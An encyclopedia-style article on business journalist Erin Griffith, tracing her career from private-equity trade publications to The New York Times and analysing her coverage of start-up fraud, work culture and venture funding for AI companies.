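# Erin Griffith: A Technology Reporter's Career and Her Coverage of Start-Ups and AI

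## Her career from the buyout trade press to The New York Times

Erin Griffith is an American business journalist who covers start-ups and venture capital for The New York Times from San Francisco. A start-up is a young company meant to grow fast, usually on investors' money and often before it makes a profit. Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in start-ups in exchange for part ownership. Griffith joined the Times in July 2018, after more than a decade at trade publications, websites and magazines. She first covered mergers and private equity funds, which buy established companies, often with borrowed money, and sell them later.

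### How the two kinds of fund make money

A young company with no profit can rarely borrow from a bank, because it has no earnings to pay the interest and little property to offer as security, so it sells shares instead. Venture firms collect money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy people, and use it to buy stakes in perhaps a few dozen start-ups. A start-up that survives raises more money in rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on), and each round sets a new price for the shares. If an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of the company, its valuation is $100 million, even if it has sold nothing. A unicorn is a privately held start-up that its investors value at $1 billion or more.

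The fund receives no cash until somebody buys its shares in the start-up. That can happen when a larger company takes over the start-up, or when the start-up sells shares to the public on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO). Results vary widely. In August 2017 the network equipment maker Cisco agreed to pay $320 million for Springpath, which had raised about $34 million of venture money, as Griffith (2017) reported in *Term Sheet*, her daily deals newsletter for the business magazine Fortune. Ten months earlier, Griffith (2016) had reported in *Term Sheet* that Verizon was buying the technology behind Vessel, a video company that had raised $132.5 million, for an undisclosed price and planned to shut the service down. A venture fund expects several outcomes like Vessel's and needs a few like Springpath's, or better, to make up for them.

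Private equity funds mostly buy companies that already have steady sales, and they rely on borrowed money to do it. A fund might buy a company for $100 million, using $40 million of its own money and borrowing the other $60 million. If it later sells the company for $130 million, it repays the loan and keeps $70 million. Leaving interest aside, that is a 75% gain on its own money, compared with 30% for a buyer who borrowed nothing. If the company sells for only $70 million, the fund is left with $10 million and has lost three quarters of what it put in. The company itself usually has to repay the loan, so a bad year can push it into bankruptcy.

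In a March 2017 column, *What Kills More Jobs, Private Equity or Venture Capital?*, Griffith (2017) compared the two industries. Michael Moritz, a venture capitalist at Sequoia Capital, had attacked private equity in the Times for its risky debts, its layoffs and its managers' tax break. He thought its old name, leveraged buyouts, was more accurate. Griffith answered that the technology industry was just as guilty of killing jobs, mainly by making them obsolete, and that its talk of improving the world "only adds insult to injury". She wanted the industry to admit the damage, not to halt technical progress to save redundant jobs. Despite its headline, the column gives no count of jobs lost to either industry. Its argument is about why public anger had moved from Wall Street to Silicon Valley, both of which Griffith had covered by then.

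### Buyouts, advertising and the New York start-ups

Griffith graduated from Ohio University in 2005 with a degree in journalism, according to Ohio Forum, an alumni page. She then spent four years covering mergers and alternative assets, a category that includes private equity, for publications owned by the Financial Times and Reuters. The four-year figure comes from *Erin Griffith*, a biography she wrote for a directory of speakers. Her first employer among these publications was Mergermarket, a news service on mergers and acquisitions. There she broke news of company auctions in consumer products, retail, clothing, and food and drink, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. In these auctions, the seller's bankers privately invite several bidders, so news of who is selling is valuable to rival bidders and shareholders well before it interests anyone else.

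In the autumn of 2007 she moved to Thomson Reuters to cover private equity. She was a senior reporter for peHUB, a website for people in venture capital and buyouts, and associate editor of Buyouts magazine. The timing was bad, as she wrote in a farewell post on peHUB's *Erin Griffith* page. The buyout firm Blackstone had just sold shares to the public, and the credit crunch was beginning. Once banks stopped lending, funds could not finance new purchases, and the companies they had bought with debt at the top of the market struggled to repay it. She wrote headlines such as "Merry Christmas, Your Firm May Fail", and her coverage turned to layoffs, bankruptcies, writedowns (a fund's admission that a company it owns has lost value) and clawbacks, in which investors recover profits that a fund's managers took too early.

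She estimated that she wrote nearly 1,500 articles in two years, or about three every working day. At that pace, much of the work was gathering and sorting information. A weekly post listed the credit ratings that agencies had raised or cut for companies under private equity ownership. Another post linked a study of hospital mergers by the ratings agency Moody's to two recent purchases by buyout investors, and included a line on what these meant for the remaining not-for-profit hospitals. But Griffith (2017) recalled in *Term Sheet* that Dan Primack, who had created peHUB and hired her, also taught her to be "an opinionated blogger-journalist-columnist hybrid" before that was a recognised kind of job.

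She left peHUB in the spring of 2010. In 2011 she joined Adweek, an advertising trade magazine, as a staff writer covering technology and digital media, her first job outside finance. She moved to PandoDaily in 2012 to cover New York start-ups.

PandoDaily was itself a start-up. Sarah Lacy, formerly of the technology site TechCrunch, launched it in January 2012, and her old boss Michael Arrington was among its investors, as Roush (2012) reported in *Lacy launches tech news site*. The investors put in $2.5 million in total. Om Malik, a San Francisco writer and investor, listed the backers, who included Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Chris Dixon as individuals, and seed funds such as Lerer Ventures and Greylock's. The site therefore depended on people who made their living investing in the kind of companies it covered. Griffith had learned the buyout beat at a company that sold news to buyout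 firms, and she learned the start-up beat at one with the same kind of owners as the companies she wrote about. This is not evidence that any investor shaped her articles.

### Fortune and *Term Sheet*

Primack had left Thomson Reuters in August 2010 to build a newsletter and site like peHUB's for Fortune.com, according to the blog post *peHUB and peHUB Wire Will Continue After Primack Leaves* (2010). Griffith credited him with helping her get into Fortune as well. The magazine was recruiting for its website, which was due to separate from CNNMoney later in 2014, and she resigned from PandoDaily to join it. Her earliest pieces in Fortune's *Erin Griffith* index date from the last days of January 2014. They were an exclusive on the sale of part of an online advertising company and an article on whether time was running out for Yahoo's chief executive. Within a week she also reported on the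 demand for Uber's early investors. By the time she left, the index had more than 900 entries.

As a senior writer she had room for longer work than at any earlier post. She co-wrote a cover story on unicorns in 2015 and had another in 2016, on the race between Silicon Valley and Detroit to build driverless cars. Alan Murray, Fortune's editor, gave her a column, "Boom with a View", on start-ups and the technology industry. Her essays there on start-up culture and fraud drew more notice than the rest of her magazine work. According to HumanX's *Erin Griffith*, her speaker biography for a technology conference, the column won a National Headliner award in 2016 and an honourable mention for commentary in 2017 from SABEW, an American association of business journalists. The source for both honours is that biography, not the awarding bodies' lists of winners.

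In October 2016 Primack left Fortune to join a new venture by co-founders of the news organisation Politico (Roush, 2016, *Primack leaving Fortune for new venture*). Griffith had already stood in for him during his summer holiday, and Murray gave her the Term Sheet newsletter two weeks after the news of his departure. In his announcement, reprinted in *Fortune names Griffith to take over Term Sheet* (Roush, 2016), Murray called it Fortune's most widely read newsletter. Her first edition went out on 26 October.

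Term Sheet, named after the short document that sets out the main conditions of an investment, went out every weekday morning. Griffith opened with commentary, followed by a list of the day's venture deals, private equity deals, IPOs, company sales, new funds and job changes. Colleagues helped compile the list, and firms could send in their own items. The lists show fairly precisely what an outsider can learn about private companies. In the edition of 21 August 2017, all six venture items gave the amount raised, but none gave a valuation. Only two of the ten private equity items included a figure, one for an investment of more than $100 million and the other for failed takeover bids. Start-ups probably announce their funding because it helps them attract staff and customers, while buyout funds have less reason to advertise a price. Reporters have to get the missing numbers from people with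 an interest in how those numbers look.

Her commentary depended on the same people. In her second edition, Griffith pointed readers to an anonymous tip box and an app for disappearing messages. She also wrote that merger bankers liked to tell her the market for technology IPOs was permanently broken, and noted that they had a financial reason to say so. Bankers earned handsome fees on deals such as Qualcomm's $47 billion purchase of the chipmaker NXP, while those working on the coming IPO of Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were probably doing it almost free for the prestige. Griffith called private valuations inflated. Adam Neumann, the head of the office-rental company WeWork, gave her the reason when he said that a private valuation is only the price on which one seller and one buyer agree. Snap hoped to raise up to $4 billion at a valuation of $25 billion to $35 billion, so even in a public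 offering, buyers would be paying for about a ninth to a sixth of the company, and the price of those shares would determine the valuation of the whole company.

Along with taking on *Term Sheet*, Griffith co-chaired Brainstorm Tech, Fortune's annual technology conference in Aspen, for a year. Such a conference needs executives and investors to accept invitations, and technology reporters write about many of the same people. Griffith described the year only as "a breeze" and thanked two colleagues for making it one.

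Griffith gave up the *Term Sheet* newsletter after ten months and, by her own count, 200 editions, because it left no time for other work she wanted to do. She told readers she was going to Wired "to do a lot more of what I was doing before", meaning in-depth reporting, analysis, columns and features. She called the decision difficult and said she would miss the replies that started arriving each morning as soon as an edition went out. Her last edition appeared on 25 August 2017, though Fortune went on publishing articles she had already finished into September. Six years later, Sraders (2023) gave up the same newsletter and, in *A bittersweet farewell*, counted Griffith among its "prestigious alumni".

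### Wired and the Times

Griffith started at Wired on 11 September 2017 as a senior writer in its New York office. Nicholas Thompson, the editor, said he expected her to break news from the New York technology world and Silicon Valley, as Roush (2017) reported in *Fortune's Griffith is joining Wired magazine*. In less than a year there, she covered technology companies and trends, including blockchain (the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies) and a start-up that sold Viagra, and wrote a December column on how opinion had turned against the industry.

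On 12 June 2018 the Times announced that it had hired her to cover start-ups and venture capital from San Francisco. In a memo reprinted in *NY Times hires Griffith to cover start-ups and VC* (Roush, 2018), Pui-Wing Tam, the technology editor, and Ellen Pollock, the business editor, praised her for showing where the momentum in technology was heading, and cited the two Fortune covers and the Wired column. They wanted someone on the beat then because some of the largest start-ups had disrupted old industries and were about to go public, which would probably create "another generation of billionaires". They thought the conduct of these companies and their investors would shape the next stories about the industry.

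Editors write such memos to welcome a colleague, so the compliments are weak evidence of quality. The job description is more useful because it shows that Tam and Pollock wanted coverage of how founders and investors behave, written for readers who had no money in the deals. *Term Sheet* had mostly recorded who paid whom. The move also took her from New York, where she had covered venture firms for years, to the region where many of the largest have their offices.

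She started that July. OnePitch (2020), in the notes to a podcast interview, described her as a correspondent covering technology start-ups and venture capital. In 2026, me.sh's *Erin Griffith* profile, compiled from other web pages, listed the same title and beat. Within that beat, companies that build or sell artificial intelligence have become one of her main subjects.

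## Her essays on start-up culture and fraud

Griffith's best-known longer articles keep returning to a start-up saying, "fake it till you make it", which means that a young company should act as if it had already succeeded until it has. Since 2016 she has written about where this turns into deceit and who gains from it. She argued in her own voice at Fortune and Wired, and once in the Times. In her Times news reports, she mostly sets out what founders, investors and prosecutors say, and her own view shows only in some linking sentences. Fortune printed the word "column" above pieces of argument such as her *The Era of ‘Founder-Friendly’ Startup Investing Is Over* (2017).

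### How exaggeration becomes fraud

*The Ugly Unethical Underside of Silicon Valley* (Griffith, 2016) opens with Hampton Creek, a vegan food company. Its employees and contractors had secretly bought its eggless mayonnaise from grocery stores for more than a year, allegedly to make it look popular to the chains that stocked it. Hampton Creek denied wrongdoing and called the purchases quality control. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had invested in the company, did not know about the purchases when he told a conference in September 2015 that it was "doing awesome" and that the journalist questioning him did not know what was going on.

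Griffith grouped Hampton Creek with nine other companies, including the blood-testing start-up Theranos, then under criminal investigation, and Zenefits, a human resources company that admitted its staff had cheated on compulsory training. She thought the scandals had a common theme, and that it was time to ask whether start-up culture itself was the problem. People in the industry were calling such companies exceptions, or bad apples.

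Griffith reasons mostly from incentives. A founder has to sell people something that does not exist yet, so some exaggeration is part of the job. One investment as successful as Facebook can make up for all of a venture fund's failures, so the fund's partners lose little by pressing every founder for impossible projections. The most sought-after founders can withhold unflattering numbers from their investors. Buyers in what was then Uber's latest funding round reportedly received no financial information beyond a list of risks. Griffith compared such disclosures to the "liar loans" of the 2000s, American mortgages for which borrowers stated their own income and nobody checked it.

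Founders also kept control of their companies. Elizabeth Holmes, the head of Theranos, held shares with 100 votes each, and Griffith later recalled that one venture firm, Felicis Ventures, had given up its right to vote against founders. People in the industry didn't fear regulators much either. In March 2016 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, went to Stanford to warn start-ups about inflated valuations, but few of the investors Griffith asked remembered the visit.

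What investors told her is probably the best evidence for this argument, better than the list of scandals. Dave McClure, who ran the start-up fund 500 Startups, said that misrepresentation did not always stop his firm from investing. One founder who approached the fund said he had "attended" a college where he had only sneaked into some lectures. McClure had no obvious reason to lie about tolerating misrepresentation, since the admission makes investors like him look bad.

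Adam Lashinsky, a Fortune colleague who had covered Silicon Valley for almost two decades, at first doubted her case because every industry has bad actors who keep the courts busy. In *Tech's Unhealthy Cult of Entrepreneurialism*, however, Lashinsky (2017) concluded that she had debunked the bad-apple theory. He was endorsing a colleague's work and added no new cases, and his original doubt is hard to dismiss. To show that start-ups are worse than other businesses, Griffith would have needed a rate of deceit for each, since ten bad companies would be alarming among fifty but unremarkable among ten thousand.

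Griffith printed two figures on how common the problem is, and they seem to conflict. Jakub Kostecki, whose firm StartupFactCheck investigates young companies for investors, said that three-quarters of the 150 he had examined gave investors misleading or purposely incomplete information. AngelList, a platform for early-stage investing, said it had arranged 1,100 investments in six years without a single incident of fraud. Both can be true, because Kostecki's count included founders who called people on a free trial "customers", which is far from a crime. Investors may also have hired him to check companies that already worried them. AngelList could count only the frauds that somebody had noticed, its investments were small enough that few people would look hard, and it had a business to promote. These figures suggest that exaggeration is common among very young companies, but they don't establish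 the rate of fraud. Griffith wrote only that faking "feels more prevalent than ever".

### From accusations to verdicts

Griffith returned to the phrase in her last Fortune column, *The Tech Bubble Conversation Is Dead* (2017), writing that scandals had made the industry question it. The New York Times' *The End of Faking It in Silicon Valley* (2023) reported its apparent end. The article followed two weeks in which the authorities arrested the founder Charlie Javice, a jury convicted another founder, Rishi Shah, and a judge told Holmes to begin an 11-year prison sentence.

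Javice had sold Frank, a start-up that helped students with financial aid, to JPMorgan Chase for $175 million. According to an SEC complaint, she asked an employee to fabricate thousands of user accounts and assured her staff that nobody would end up in "orange jumpsuits". Shah had co-founded Outcome Health, which sold drug advertisements on screens in doctors' offices. The company raised $488 million while boasting of growth and profits, but it was missing its revenue targets and overbilling its customers.

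Griffith had much better evidence than in 2016, when she relied heavily on press reports and lawsuits, and several of the companies denied the accusations. She could now cite official complaints that recounted particular conversations, as well as verdicts convicting Shah of 19 counts of fraud and his co-founder, Shradha Agarwal, of 15. Some cases, including Javice's, were still only accusations. Prosecutors alleged that she had claimed 4.25 million users for Frank when it had fewer than 300,000, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon. A jury found her guilty in 2025.

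In 2016 Griffith had asked why founders lied, but in 2023 she asked why the law was catching up with them. She suggested that the fall in funding was responsible, because people overlook bad behaviour when times are good. Hedge funds and other traditional investors had also put money into start-ups, and they were more willing to go to court than venture firms, which had feared for their reputations. The Justice Department was also urging prosecutors to "be bold". She cited Alexander Dyck, a finance professor at the University of Toronto, on the conditions that breed fraud: novel business models, founders with a lot of control and backers who do not always supervise them. Griffith had made much the same diagnosis in Fortune, but in her own voice and with more sarcasm.

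In the later article, the investors who had egged founders on in 2016 appear in court papers as victims. Griffith's reporting does not entirely excuse them. Outcome Health's backers let its founders cash out $225 million of shares. Todd Cozzens, whose firm lost 90% of the $15 million it had invested, said that missed targets and other "sloppiness" had not deterred him. He also said that the fraud itself, an altered sales report, would have been hard for an outsider to detect.

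A run of prosecutions, like a list of scandals, is a poor measure of how common fraud is. The number of cases depends on how many founders cheat, how many of them are caught, and how many of those caught are charged. Suppose 100 founders cheat, investigators catch ten, and prosecutors charge two. If a downturn doubles the number caught to 20 and bolder prosecutors charge half of them, cases rise from two to ten even though no more founders have cheated. Griffith's explanations are reasons to expect this kind of rise.

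The later article also undercuts a warning in the earlier one. In 2016, Griffith wrote that recklessness with financial truth was often a sign that a bubble was about to deflate. But funding for American technology start-ups kept growing, reaching $344 billion in 2021. By her 2023 account, the downturn that eventually followed exposed the frauds.

### Founders who refused the money

If investors push founders to promise too much, founders can avoid the pressure by not taking their money. In *More Start-Ups Have an Unfamiliar Message for Venture Capitalists: Get Lost*, Griffith (2019) reported on founders who had tried this. About 50 founders had met in the basement of a New York bar at the invitation of Frank Denbow, who ran a T-shirt start-up. He said that venture capital could make companies "accelerate straight into the ground" by encouraging them to expand too fast.

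Her most detailed example is the gaming company Arkadium. Its founders started it in 2001 without venture money, and the business couldn't pay them a salary for four years. It grew steadily, and in 2013 they accepted $5 million from investors, largely because rivals were raising so much. The investors expected further rounds and then a sale or a public offering, while the founders wanted 20% annual revenue growth and time to develop a new product. In September 2018 Arkadium used its profits to buy the investors out.

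Griffith also described funds with gentler terms. One, run by Bryce Roberts, let start-ups use sales revenue to buy back the fund's shares, and capped its return at three times what it had invested. With that cap, if the fund put equal sums into ten companies and seven returned nothing, it would lose money even if the other three paid the maximum. A conventional fund could lose everything on nine and still do very well if the tenth grew fiftyfold. A capped fund therefore needs companies that survive, and gains little from backing a plan with a small chance of vast success.

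Investors replied within days. In *Cause Or Effect?*, Fred Wilson (2019), a partner at Union Square Ventures, held founders partly responsible. He argued that they had gained bargaining power over two decades and used it to push valuations up. Funds may then have had to raise more money to buy the same share of a company. A fifth of a start-up costs $2 million at a valuation of $10 million, and $8 million at $40 million. This is a fair point about who made the funds so large, but it does not answer the founders' complaint, because larger funds need larger successes and have more reason to demand growth. Dan Primack, Griffith's former boss, disputed that need in a tweet that Wilson reprinted, writing that early-stage investors might want a unicorn but had settled for less before unicorns were common.

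The investor Jason Calacanis was blunter. *Founders Can Just Say No to VCs* (Gordon, 2019) reports him as saying that none of the institutions that fund venture firms wanted start-ups with modest growth. Griffith had reported that some endowments and pension funds were exploring the alternatives. But the one such investor she quoted, Rukaiyah Adams of the Meyer Memorial Trust, spoke of investors' responsibility for social harm and did not promise the new funds any money. Gordon, who earned his living by recommending investments in start-ups, including crowdfunded ones, had little sympathy for founders who felt force-fed venture capital, since they could raise money from the public through crowdfunding.

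None of these critics mentioned that the companies in the article are survivors, which is perhaps the main weakness of its evidence. KiwiCo, which sells activity kits for children, was profitable on sales of nearly $100 million in 2018 and was turning investors away, but it had already taken more than $10 million from them. A start-up that refused venture money and then died for lack of it would be much harder for a reporter to find. Griffith did report the drawbacks of refusing, such as founders living on savings and credit cards, and she wrote that the new models were a tiny part of the market. She lets in her own opinion when she writes that countless start-ups grew too fast and died, "possibly unnecessarily". The founders' case depends on that claim, but she offers no measure of it.

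One figure in the article also conflicts with her earlier work. The data firm CB Insights put American venture investment in 2018 at $99.5 billion, the highest since 2000. In Fortune, she had used figures from a rival firm, PitchBook, to show that the $73 billion invested in 2016 far exceeded the dotcom peak of $45 billion. If CB Insights is right, the dotcom peak was more than twice $45 billion, and 2016 did not set a record.

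Denbow, who had no scandal to explain away, commented under Wilson's post that many of his founder friends "feel like they have to put on a front" and chase visions they do not believe in to look presentable to investors. Griffith had made a similar argument in Fortune.

### What people in technology believe about themselves

People who think they are doing good find it easier to fake it. In her December 2016 column *Is the Tech Industry Doomed To Be Hated?*, Griffith (2016) discussed Om Malik's warning that Silicon Valley would be an even bigger villain by 2020 because it lacked empathy for people its products hurt, such as truck drivers whom self-driving vehicles would replace. A year later, in her Wired essay "The Other Tech Bubble", she wrote that technology workers had already become the villains of 2017, as Wall Street bankers had been in 2008. The title refers to a bubble of attitude,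 in which people still asked whether they could build something and not whether they should, while outsiders had grown wary of start-ups that flouted regulations and of artificial intelligence that might eliminate jobs.

Daniel Nichter, in *Tech Workers Are Good People*, quoted these claims and called them sweeping. He asked whom she was accusing, since she seemed to lump together founders, investors, employees and whole companies. He also saw no evidence that the world had lost its fascination with Silicon Valley, where money and job applicants were still arriving. Both objections are sound, though he noted that they applied less to her Fortune essay, which gave many specific cases. His counterargument was weaker. He wrote that he could probably name two good actors for every bad one, but another list of examples gives no better idea of the proportions.

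Wendy Liu, a former Google intern and start-up founder, recognised herself in the essay. In *Silicon Inquiry*, Liu (2018) recalled attributing criticism of the industry to ignorance or jealousy. Her company set out to do data science but ended up selling consumer data to advertisers, because nothing else looked profitable. She and her co-founders worked 80-hour weeks and needed to believe the work was part of a heroic story. Her memoir is only one person's account and can't establish how common this belief is, but it shows how a founder can hold on to it while her business turns into something she despises.

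In January 2019, Griffith wrote about long working hours in a first-person New York Times essay, *Why Are Young People Pretending to Love Work?* It opens with her admission that she has never thanked God it was Monday. At WeWork's New York offices she found neon signs reading "Hustle harder" and water-cooler cucumbers carved with advice not to stop when tired. In San Francisco, she wrote, productivity had become almost spiritual, so any perk that let people work longer seemed good in itself. She argued that the myths of overwork last "because they justify the extreme wealth created for a small group of elite techies". *The Gospel of ‘Work as Fulfillment’* (2021), which quotes that line, adds that employers profit because people who think income comes second will work longer without higher wages.

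Slogans on an office wall show what a landlord thought would please its tenants, but not how long anybody worked or whether the enthusiasm was pretended. A student writing for Her Campus, a student magazine site, felt attacked by Griffith's article because she found hard study fulfilling. TalkPoverty's *Burnout Is a Capitalism Problem, Not a Millennial One* (2019) objected that essays like Griffith's describe a narrow, mostly white and middle-class group as if it were a generation. Somebody who cleans toilets and supports two generations at home never expected a dream job, and wants respect and enough to live on. This objection weakens the headline's claim about "young people" more than Griffith's answer about who profits, since TalkPoverty also blamed employers who treat their workers as disposable.

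## Her reporting on the AI boom

Griffith first wrote about artificial intelligence at Fortune, where it was one of several technologies that excited investors. *Who Will Build the Next Great Car Company?* (2016), her cover story on driverless cars, focused mainly on who would make money from the technology. General Motors had just paid $1 billion for Cruise Automation, a start-up with 40 employees and no plan for bringing its technology to market. In her account, the deal ended months of hesitation. Toyota, Volkswagen, Apple and Google all made transport deals in May.

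Griffith argued that neither Detroit nor Silicon Valley could easily develop driverless cars alone. Carmakers feared moving both too fast and too slowly, and one executive did not want to be "iPod-ed like the music industry". Technology companies had hardly any experience building cars, and even Tesla had delivered every new model late. The possible reward was large because Uber paid about 75% of its income to drivers, and a driverless fleet could free that money to buy and maintain the cars.

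Everyone Griffith interviewed insisted that driverless cars were coming, but most worked for companies that had invested in them. Predictions of when they would arrive ranged from the next year to 2050. Griffith compared the cars of 2016 to the Phantom Auto, a remote-controlled car that toured the United States in the 1930s until it ran into ten people at a demonstration. Even so, she ended by predicting that self-driving cars would completely transform everything she could see from a Detroit motorway. She profiled Cruise's founders that September in *Driven in the Valley* (2016). GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

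In her column *It's Time to Take AI Seriously* (2017), Griffith is less certain than the headline suggests. She opens with three signs of a fad: good venture capitalists complain about valuations, big companies buy start-ups that are barely businesses, and executives talk about their strategy for the trend. AI seemed to be heading that way. Venture firms had put $5 billion into 658 AI companies in 2016, 61% more than in 2015, and corporations had bought at least 40. An executive at Salesforce, one of the buyers, said such start-ups "are not businesses."

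Griffith then gave a counterexample to her own test. Google bought Android for around $50 million in 2005, when it had no business model, and it became the most popular mobile operating system. Early excitement without profits can therefore accompany either a fad or a revolution, and the column leaves open which of them AI was. She wrote that AI could be part of every business process in every industry within five years. She also listed chatbots among the trends that people had wrongly called the future, five years and nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

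Griffith's *A Boom With A View* index lists 15 pieces from December 2016 to September 2017, and this column is the only one with AI in its headline. A month earlier she had asked whether virtual reality would finally go mainstream.

### Money for AI and a slump for everyone else

Start-up funding began to fall in early 2022, as interest rates rose and many unprofitable companies could not keep growing as fast as they had during the pandemic. Higher rates hurt start-ups because their investors wait years to be paid. A promise of $100 million in ten years is worth about $90 million today if a safe bond pays 1% a year, but only about $61 million if the bond pays 5%, before allowing for the chance that the start-up fails.

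ChatGPT arrived in the middle of this slump. In *Investors pour $27.1 billion into AI startups, defying a downturn*, published in the Times in July 2024, Griffith reported that many unprofitable start-ups had spent two years cutting costs, selling themselves or closing, while those working on AI thrived. According to figures from the data firm PitchBook, AI companies in the United States raised $27.1 billion from April to June, about 48% of the $56 billion raised by all start-ups.

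In 2023 the investor Tom Loverro, one of Griffith's sources, publicly predicted a "mass extinction event" for start-ups and told them to save money. A year later he told them to "pour gas" on growth, especially in AI. Loverro invests in start-ups, so his reversal is better evidence of the mood among investors than of the companies' prospects. Griffith explained that mood much as she had in 2016, reasoning that investors lose little if they are wrong about the next big thing and gain enormously if they are right.

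She also reported why AI companies needed so much money. Kruze Consulting, an accounting firm for start-ups, found that computing made up an average of 22% of expenses at 125 AI companies, compared with 10% at other software companies. The higher share does not by itself show that the AI companies bought more computing. A company that spends $10,000 on computing out of $100,000 can also reach 22% by cutting its other costs from $90,000 to about $35,000.

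### What a funding total counts

A funding total is the amount investors paid for new shares in private companies over a period. It doesn't measure sales or profits, and it generally excludes loans. One of Griffith's examples, the cloud computing company CoreWeave, raised $1.1 billion by selling shares and then borrowed $7.5 billion. Counting that loan would have lifted AI's share of the quarter's funding from 48% to about 54%.

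A few large rounds can also raise AI's share, because it is measured in dollars rather than companies. Griffith named two other large rounds, $1 billion for Scale AI, which supplies data to AI companies, and $6 billion for Elon Musk's xAI. If PitchBook counted all three share sales in the quarter, they made up 30% of the AI money. Without them, AI's share would still have been about 40%.

Kyle Stanford, an analyst at PitchBook, told Griffith that deals like xAI's were outliers and were unlikely to be repeated in the second half of 2024. "That can't happen forever," he said, according to the longer text in Deccan Herald. Very large deals have continued since then. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in early 2026. That is about twenty times xAI's round and more than double what all American start-ups raised in the quarter Griffith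 wrote about.

The closest match to her 48% is PitchBook's American figure for the first half of 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), AI companies raised $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion total, or 86%. At that rate, they raised $5 billion, the figure in her 2017 column, every two and a half days. NVCA (2026), the venture industry's trade association, put AI's share at 65.4% of $320 billion for all of 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the share was 82.7% of $515.8 billion, according to an investor's newsletter, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026).

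These shares make it look as if AI had squeezed everybody else out. Subtracting the AI money from each total gives a different picture:

| Period (United States) | AI share | All other start-ups, average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 48% | $28.9 billion |
| 2025 | 65% | $27.7 billion |
| January–June 2026 | 86% | $28.4 billion |
| January–September 2026 | 83% | $29.7 billion |

Start-ups outside AI raised roughly the same amount per quarter in 2026 as when Griffith wrote. AI's share rose because funding for AI companies grew enormously. Inflation has made the same sum worth somewhat less, and some companies that would once have counted as ordinary software firms now probably count as AI companies. Nobody can know what the other start-ups would have raised without the boom. But the figures fit her description of an AI boom in an otherwise weak market better than the idea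 that AI took money away from other start-ups.

Older start-ups are worse off than the flat total suggests. On Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, shares in start-ups that last raised money in 2021 were selling at a median of 59% below the price in that round (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). At that discount, a unicorn valued at $1 billion in 2021 would be worth about $410 million.

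The giant rounds also distort the 2026 figures, though less than one might expect. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) counted $195.6 billion for five companies in the first quarter. Without that money, AI's share of the first-half total would still have been about 74%, if all five counted as AI companies. The timing of such rounds matters more. Subtracting the first-half figures from those through September leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter, with an AI share of roughly 69%. These third-quarter figures are approximate because data firms revise earlier quarters as they learn of more deals.

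Other counts of the third quarter are similar. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) used worldwide data from Crunchbase, which put AI at $102 billion of $159 billion in venture funding, or 64%. About a third of the total went into 27 rounds of $1 billion or more. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion worldwide for the same quarter, about $12 billion more than Crunchbase, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026).

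AI's share of funding also depends on the total used. S&P Global (2026) said that AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding. NVCA's 65.4% works out to $209 billion, nearly the same sum, but NVCA compared it with American venture deals only. A reader who sees "half" in one article and "two-thirds" in another could easily mistake the difference for growth.

Even the word "venture" is now misleading. The NVCA reported that start-ups received $320 billion in 2025, while venture firms raised only $67 billion for their own funds, the least in nine years. The firms also had money left from earlier years, but much of the difference probably came from other investors, such as large technology companies.

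### Gamma and the tiny teams

*A.I. Is Changing How Silicon Valley Builds Start-Ups*, published in the Times on 20 February 2025, covers "tiny teams", start-ups that use AI tools to reach large sales with few employees. Griffith had earlier reported on start-ups that needed billions of dollars, but these seemed to need very little. Her main example was Gamma, which makes presentation software and had 28 employees and nearly 50 million users.

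Start-ups usually raised money to hire programmers to build the product, and then more staff to sell it and answer customers. *How AI Is Changing Small Business and Entrepreneurship*, a summary by the textbook publisher McGraw Hill that draws on Griffith's article and two other texts, explains how AI is supposed to change this. Chatbots and coding tools take over part of the programming, marketing, customer research and customer service. The company then hires a few generalists instead of many specialists, and some founders limit headcount in advance. With smaller payrolls, these companies have less need for investors.

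The venture firm Afore Capital quantified the saving, and Boring Business Nerd's *AI Startups* (2025) repeats its figures. Before the AI boom, the 200 start-ups in Afore's data typically burned $1 million to generate $1 million of revenue. That cost had since dropped to $200,000, and Afore thought it might soon be $100,000. For a founder who wants to reach $10 million of revenue, the drop to $200,000 cuts the money needed from $10 million to $2 million. If investors value the company at $40 million including their own investment, the founder sells them 5% of it instead of 25%.

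Afore had invested in Gamma, so it stood to benefit from the story. The comparison is also difficult because many of the newer start-ups sell AI products that customers were eager to try. Their revenue per dollar spent would have risen even if AI had saved no work inside the companies. Gamma benefited both from selling AI and from using it internally. The Next Web's *The $2.1 Billion “worst idea ever”* describes how Gamma added AI to its existing product in 2023, letting users type in an idea and get back a designed presentation. Its growth may owe more to that feature than to its staff's use of chatbots.

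Having many users and few employees isn't new either. Instagram had 13 employees and about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012, or 2.3 million users per employee, compared with 1.8 million at Gamma. But Instagram had no revenue, and the newer claim is about sales. Gamma later reached an impressive $100 million of annual recurring revenue with around 50 people, or about $2 million per employee, according to *“Dumbest idea I’ve heard” to $100M ARR* in Lenny's Newsletter. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if everyone kept paying, which is quite a big assumption for an AI product that people are trying out.

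Gamma took venture money, which makes it a weaker example of a company that can succeed without it. South Park Commons, one of its investors, lists Accel and Andreessen Horowitz, two of the best-known venture firms, as fellow investors. Lenny's Newsletter says that Gamma has not raised significant funding and has been profitable for most of its history. The case therefore supports the more modest claim that a successful start-up may need less money than it used to. Gamma was also chosen as an example after it had succeeded, as were the founders in Griffith's 2019 article on refusing venture capital.

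Beltran (2025) reported in Fortune a reason to doubt that investors will become less important. Peter Walker of Carta, which manages share records for start-ups, expected AI to make products easier to both build and copy. Companies would then need money for marketing and distribution to stand out from others doing the same thing. In that case, start-ups would spend their savings on programmers on advertising instead. This question cannot be settled from the 2026 funding totals, because most of the money went into very large rounds and the totals exclude start-ups that raised nothing.

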